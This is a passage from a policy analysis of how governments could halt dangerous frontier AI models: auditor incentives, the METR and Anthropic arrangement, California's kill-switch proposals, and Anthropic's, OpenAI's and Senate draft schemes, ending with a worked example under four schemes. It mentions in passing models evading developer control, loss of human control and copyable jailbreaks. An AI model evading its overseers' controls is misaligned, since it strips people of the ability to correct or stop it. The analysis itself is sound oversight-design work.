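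In October, METR asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access, according to Reuters. Private interviews could reveal warnings like the one two OpenAI employees gave before the Hugging Face attack.

Some of the limits on METR at Anthropic look reasonable, while others could hide information a certifier needs. Without customer data, an evaluator can't see how often the company missed people misusing the model. But it could open its own accounts and misuse the model under supervision, which tests the monitoring without exposing anyone's private conversations. Without details of the model's design, the evaluator may have to rely on the company's explanation of why a monitor should work.

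Better access doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if their findings have little influence on its decisions. Making the certificate a condition of release would solve that problem, but it would also give the developer more reason to hide things from the evaluator. The evaluator would therefore need a legal right to access, because a developer can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily.

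### Lenient auditors and their mistakes

Suppose a developer pays an auditor $20 million a year and will keep the contract going for another five years if its next model passes. Refusing the model would cost the auditor $100 million in fees. To make a dishonest pass a bad bet, the expected penalty has to be larger than that:

q × L > G

where q is the chance that somebody discovers the auditor's leniency, L is the penalty and G is what the auditor gains by being lenient. If the authority catches one such case in ten, L has to exceed $1 billion, which would bankrupt any of the nonprofits several times over. If it re-checks enough work to catch half of them, $200 million is enough, though still too much for most. If the authority chooses the auditor and pays it, G falls close to zero, and the threat of losing accreditation should be sufficient. Preventing the conflict of interest is therefore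 much cheaper than punishing it.

Honest auditors make mistakes too, and victims may sue them. After the ruling in Schmitt's case, each country's law determined whether patients could get damages from TÜV. The French courts spent years on the question before a Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in 2021. Some liability is useful because it gives auditors another reason to be thorough. But if a small auditor could owe billions for missing something nobody knew how to test for, it would refuse every difficult model or leave the business, and it might not find an insurer. A law could cap damages for honest mistakes and remove the cap for auditors who lied or skipped required tests. The developer should remain liable whether or not the auditor is, unless the legislature has deliberately adopted something like Ball's bargain.

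A developer can also try several auditors until one passes its model. If each of five auditors has a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent, a developer that can try all five has a 67 percent chance of getting a certificate from at least one. The Illinois act does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year. A certification law should require the developer to register the model with the authority before the audit begins, so that a refusal stays on record and any second auditor that disagrees has to explain why.

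Registration wouldn't stop auditors from becoming lenient in advance to get hired, which is a subtler kind of shopping. That pressure could be strong in frontier AI because there are so few customers. An auditor that offended two of the five largest developers might lose 40 percent of its market, while an accountant who loses one client has hundreds of others.

### When a public body should do the work

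*Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* (Stein et al., 2024) draws on auditing in nine other regimes to decide which AI audits governments should do themselves. It concludes that public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of models, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. It gives three reasons: the harm could be very large, the information is sensitive, and a developer's claims are expensive to verify. It says private auditors under public supervision could handle audits of governance and security, which are well established in other industries, and tests that only require sending a model questions and reading its answers.

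Under that division, CAISI or another government body would test whether Model X could help someone make a pathogen, and might use classified knowledge in the test. A private auditor would check whether the developer had followed its protocol, protected the weights and kept its logs. A mistake in the pathogen test could kill thousands of people, and no auditor could cover the damages. Checking logs is closer to what accountants and security firms already do, and the authority can repeat the work to see whether the auditor was honest.

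The companies have not followed this division. METR, a private nonprofit, is the one with employee-like access to Anthropic. The government had not built up the staff for this work, and developers may be more willing to open their systems to a nonprofit than to a government that switched off Fable 5. The arrangement makes sense while METR only publishes findings. If release required METR's approval, a private group that Anthropic chose would be deciding a matter of public safety, and officials would need enough expertise to know when to overrule it.

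If Stein et al. are right, delegating audits won't save governments much money. They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits, as regulators of nuclear power and medicines do. A government with only a few dozen specialists would do better to assign them to the most dangerous capabilities and to re-checking auditors' work than to spread them across every model.

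## Schemes that divide the work between auditors, officials and courts

Halting a dangerous model requires finding out what it does, deciding whether the finding justifies action, and issuing an order that the developer must obey. A different body can take each step. Search warrants often work this way, with detectives collecting the evidence, a prosecutor deciding whether to apply, and a judge granting or refusing the warrant.

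Splitting the work makes a wrongful halt less likely, because several bodies would have to make the same mistake. It also makes the release of a dangerous model more likely. If evaluators notice 90 percent of dangerous models, officials act on 90 percent of the reports, and judges grant 90 percent of the justified requests, the scheme stops only about 73 percent of dangerous models.

### Newsom's order and his expert panel

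On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed an executive order that gave state agencies and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists four ideas they had to consider. The first three would require frontier companies to host auditors on site, get an independent verification organisation to check their safety frameworks and risk reports, and have a "kill switch" that such an organisation would keep testing. The fourth would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover events like the Hugging Face attack.

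Outside checks on the safety frameworks would come close to certification, because the verification organisation would also judge whether the standards used in the check were adequate. But none of the four ideas would make a model's release depend on the result.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that parts of Governor Newsom's order had been in SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024. The order did not itself require any company to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that it did speed up the auditor scheme in SB 813 by telling the state to publish its auditor criteria by 1 May 2027.

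The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers: Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for competing private regulators; Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office; Jason Goldman, who was the first White House chief digital officer; and Rob Reich of Stanford, who advised the US AI Safety Institute.

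### Anthropic's letter

Anthropic sent California Governor Gavin Newsom its own proposal in a letter on 15 October, which Politico published on 27 October. According to the news site Infobae, independent evaluators would report the risks they found to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to halt a company's models if he concluded that they posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. The court could block a model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*).

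This is a power to block, so a model would stay on the market unless the attorney general persuaded a judge.

California's attorney general can already ask for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, as Rob Bonta did in November. Under the letter's proposal, evaluators inside the company would report their findings to him, whereas Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. He would also have a statute written for this danger, which would give a judge less reason to abstain and more reason to apply the presumption in the government's favour from the waste-site case.

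The trigger needs clearer wording. In the letter's most quoted sentence, a "serious risk" is enough for the government to go to court, but the procedure requires imminent catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face attack was serious, but it killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. The trigger is also unclear for a model that can help make a pathogen, because an attacker might need a year to use its instructions. The attorney general could act in time if it is enough that the company is about to release the model, but if the attack itself must be imminent, he would have to wait until the instructions had circulated for months.

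Infobae reports that evaluators would get access comparable to what banks give their outside auditors and similar to what the company's own risk assessors have. The company could withhold sensitive customer data and technical details unrelated to the risk. Large developers would also publish risk reports at least every six months.

Developers would pay into a state-managed fund instead of paying evaluators directly. Officials would rate the evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and their record of detecting risks. The state could then require each developer to use at least one highly rated evaluator, or assign evaluators at random or in rotation. Random assignment and central payment resemble the reforms that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. Requiring only a high rating would be weaker, because a developer could still choose the most lenient of the highly rated evaluators.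 The ratings would also be hard to get right, because officials can count the dangers an evaluator found but not the ones it missed.

News reports differ on what Anthropic said about kill switches. An early Reuters story, which CNA carried, said the company opposes requiring switches that can shut down whole models. *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Rozen, 2026), a fuller version of the story, says instead that Anthropic warned of a "false sense of reassurance". Infobae adds that the letter calls for every frontier developer to be able to stop its models quickly. Anthropic therefore seems to object to a law built around a whole-model switch, but not to having one.

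It favors disabling a single agent or cutting off one customer, and withdrawing an entire model only in extreme situations. This approach makes sense when one agent misbehaves, but it would do little about a jailbreak that anyone can copy, because another customer could soon use the same one.

Anthropic also has a commercial relationship with the state it was advising. In June, California agreed to make Anthropic's Claude models available to all state agencies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership, providing Anthropic tools to state agencies* (2026). An attorney general who asked a judge to halt Claude might be asking to shut down a tool that other state employees used every day.

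### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI sent Newsom its recommendations on 20 October. Stanciuc reports that it too supported shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies, but not court orders to block risky models. Under that plan, an auditor could find a serious danger and the company would be able to shut the model down, but the state would gain no new power to make it do so.

OpenAI had a reason to leave this out. By then nine states had sued it, and Florida was asking a judge to stop it from developing new models without outside approval. A letter endorsing that kind of order in principle would have been useful to Florida's lawyers. But OpenAI might also think courts are bad at this job, as do many people with no stake in the lawsuits.

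### Anthropic's draft for Congress

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Its Own AI Safety Bill To Lawmakers*, which relies on Politico, says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

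Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models periodically, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI models*, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt a model, and no other federal agency or officer could halt one independently either.

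Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that helped with fraud. Victims could presumably still sue for damages, and a large developer could afford to pay for such harm. But the bill's numerical thresholds come from SB 53, where they help determine which dangers a company must write about, and they are much more demanding as a condition for stopping a model.

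They also measure how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is. A model almost certain to cause 40 deaths and little other damage would fall below the threshold, while one with a 1 percent chance of causing 10,000 deaths might meet it if a judge considered that risk foreseeable and imminent. The reported wording doesn't settle whether it would, and experience doesn't either, because no incident that the leading developers have disclosed came near the threshold, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

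Anthropic's federal draft is weaker on payment than its letter to California Governor Newsom. The draft would let developers pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. It would also override state rules on outside audits, so if Congress passed it, it could undo much of what the letter recommended.

The company has a clear interest in the draft. Commerce forced it to switch off Fable 5 in June without going to a judge, and the draft would apparently have made officials prove their case first. Protection from sudden shutdowns also matters a lot to a company preparing to sell shares. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The magazine also argues that the bill would leave regulation to a comparatively friendly federal government.

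In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the broader accusation that Anthropic was using fear to win rules that hurt start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing" and argued that simple rules with thresholds would protect start-ups. The thresholds in Anthropic's later framework support his argument. According to Baker Botts, they would cover only developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Anthropic would also be subject to its own bill. None of this shows that 50 deaths is the right number, and a company that might receive such an order has a reason to prefer a high number.

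### Letting the government block first

Senators from both parties were negotiating a different arrangement in September 2026. They included the majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that they might introduce a bill the following week.

A draft by US senators would require developers to take reasonable care, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was doing so and send government auditors to test its products. The government could block a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters reported that the senators were still discussing how much power the government would have.

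The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Rozen reports that President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, and that lawmakers had not moved the proposal forward by 28 October.

Anthropic's scheme and the Senate draft both involve officials and a judge, but they differ in which side has to go to court and prove its case. Under Anthropic's scheme, the government files the case and has to prove the danger, and the model stays available unless the judge grants a temporary order. Under the Senate draft, the company files the case and would probably have to show that officials lacked evidence or exceeded their powers. Its model stays off the market unless the judge suspends the government's decision.

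Whether a developer can sell its model during the case may matter more than who wins. If sales are blocked for six months, the model may be outdated by the time the developer wins. If sales are allowed, customers will have been using the model for those six months before an attorney general wins and stops it.

The schemes also differ in their burden of proof. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the government would lose under Anthropic's scheme and probably win under the Senate's, because a judge reviewing an official decision normally asks only whether enough evidence supported it. But if releasing a model counts as speech, *Freedman v. Maryland* might require the government to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof.

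*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report by Newsom's experts, also recommends letting officials act before a court does. California could halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would apply while a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask for a temporary injunction, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

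The developer would get the first chance to contain the problem. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the state would step in only in exceptional cases, when the developer could not or would not act. The report also notes that models already running on other people's servers are hard to disable.

Licensed auditors would supply much of the evidence. They would test models throughout training, development and deployment and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers to keep getting work, as CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch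 to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

California's legislature would have to enact these recommendations. It returns on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with it on "real shutdown authority". Congress could still interfere. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft in June that would stop states from requiring tests before release, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. They have since introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the federal government halt the deployment of dangerous models, The News International reports in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

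A legislature could also combine the two approaches. For example, officials could halt a model for 14 days on their own authority but would have to persuade a judge to extend the order. Fourteen days isn't long enough to make a model obsolete, and officials would know from the start that they would soon have to show their evidence.

### One model under four schemes

Suppose a developer plans to release Model Y on 15 March. By law, a model may not give usable help with a key step in making a pathogen in more than 1 percent of attempts. On 1 March an outside evaluator reports one success in 40 attempts. The developer repeats the test and gets none in 40.

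The evaluator hasn't shown that Model Y is over the limit, because a model exactly at the limit would produce at least one success in 40 attempts about a third of the time. The developer hasn't shown that it is under the limit either, because a model that helped in 5 percent of attempts would still have about a 13 percent chance of producing no successes in 40. Another 300 attempts would tell them much more, but would take four weeks.

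If release needs a court's approval, the developer cannot release Model Y on 15 March, because it has the burden of proof. The judge might easily mistake the developer's clean result for a refutation of the evaluator's. She would probably appoint an expert, wait for the new tests and hold a hearing. The county in the waste-site case waited about six months for a ruling on a temporary order, so a decision in June would be quick.

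An agency would hold the model back too, but its staff would have seen the same test run on other companies' models. They could order the 300 attempts on the first day and decide by mid-April. If they refused approval, the developer could appeal within the agency and then to a court. If they never answered, Model Y would stay off the market, and outsiders might not know whether the reason was scientific or political.

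An accredited auditor might finish in early April, a week after the new tests. A lenient one could sign the certificate on 14 March by combining the two results into one success in 80 attempts, or 1.25 percent, and calling that "consistent with" the 1 percent limit. The statement would be true, but it wouldn't show that the model had passed. An auditor that the developer had chosen and paid would have a reason to sign early.

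Now suppose the evaluator reports to an attorney general, who has to go to court. With a 72-hour deadline, the report arrives by 4 March, 11 days before Model Y is due to go on sale on 15 March. The attorney general has many lawyers but probably no biologists. One success in 40 attempts doesn't prove that the model is over the limit, let alone that a catastrophe is imminent. She could ask for an emergency order until the tests are finished, and a judge could rule within days, but many judges would refuse on this evidence, and the model would then go on sale.

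The new results arrive at the end of March. If they show nine successes in 300 attempts, or 3 percent, the attorney general has a much better case, and a judge might halt the model in early April. Customers would have had it for about three weeks, and if the developer had published the weights, the order would come too late. If the new tests produce no successes, the attorney general's scheme would have given customers a safe model on time, while an agency would have delayed it by a month.

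Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm each would cause. If delaying Model Y by a month costs $1 billion and there is a 10 percent chance that it is over the limit, the delay is worthwhile only if having an over-limit model out for that month would cause more than $10 billion of harm on average.

Under a rule like the Senate draft, officials could block Model Y on 14 March using the same weak evidence. The developer would then be the one in court, trying to overturn the decision, with the 40 clean attempts as its evidence.

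| Scheme | If nobody decides by launch day | Who must prove the case | Time to decide on Model Y | Expertise | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court approval | Not released | Developer | Three months or more | Weak, unless the judge appoints an expert | Higher court |
| Agency approval | Not released | Developer | About six weeks | Strong, if the agency can hire specialists | Within the agency, then a court |
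| Auditor's certificate | Not released | Developer | About five weeks, or two if the auditor is lenient | Strong, but few auditors exist | Accrediting authority |
| Evaluator, attorney general and court | Released | Attorney general | Days for an emergency order, about five weeks with full tests | Strong at the evaluator, weak afterwards | Higher court |

The attorney general could also decide not to act, perhaps because she is short of staff or reluctant to fight a large local employer. An attorney general running for higher office might instead sue over every weak report. A law could require her to give written reasons within a few days of declining to act, and could let the evaluator publish its findings.

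The law could also keep a developer from launching a model before the dispute over its safety can be examined. An evaluator's adverse report would automatically delay the release for 30 days, unless a judge lifted the delay sooner. To block the release for longer, the attorney general would still have to prove the danger. Thirty days would be just enough time to finish testing Model Y. Because the evaluator would temporarily have a certifier's power to block a release, the state should choose and pay the evaluator.
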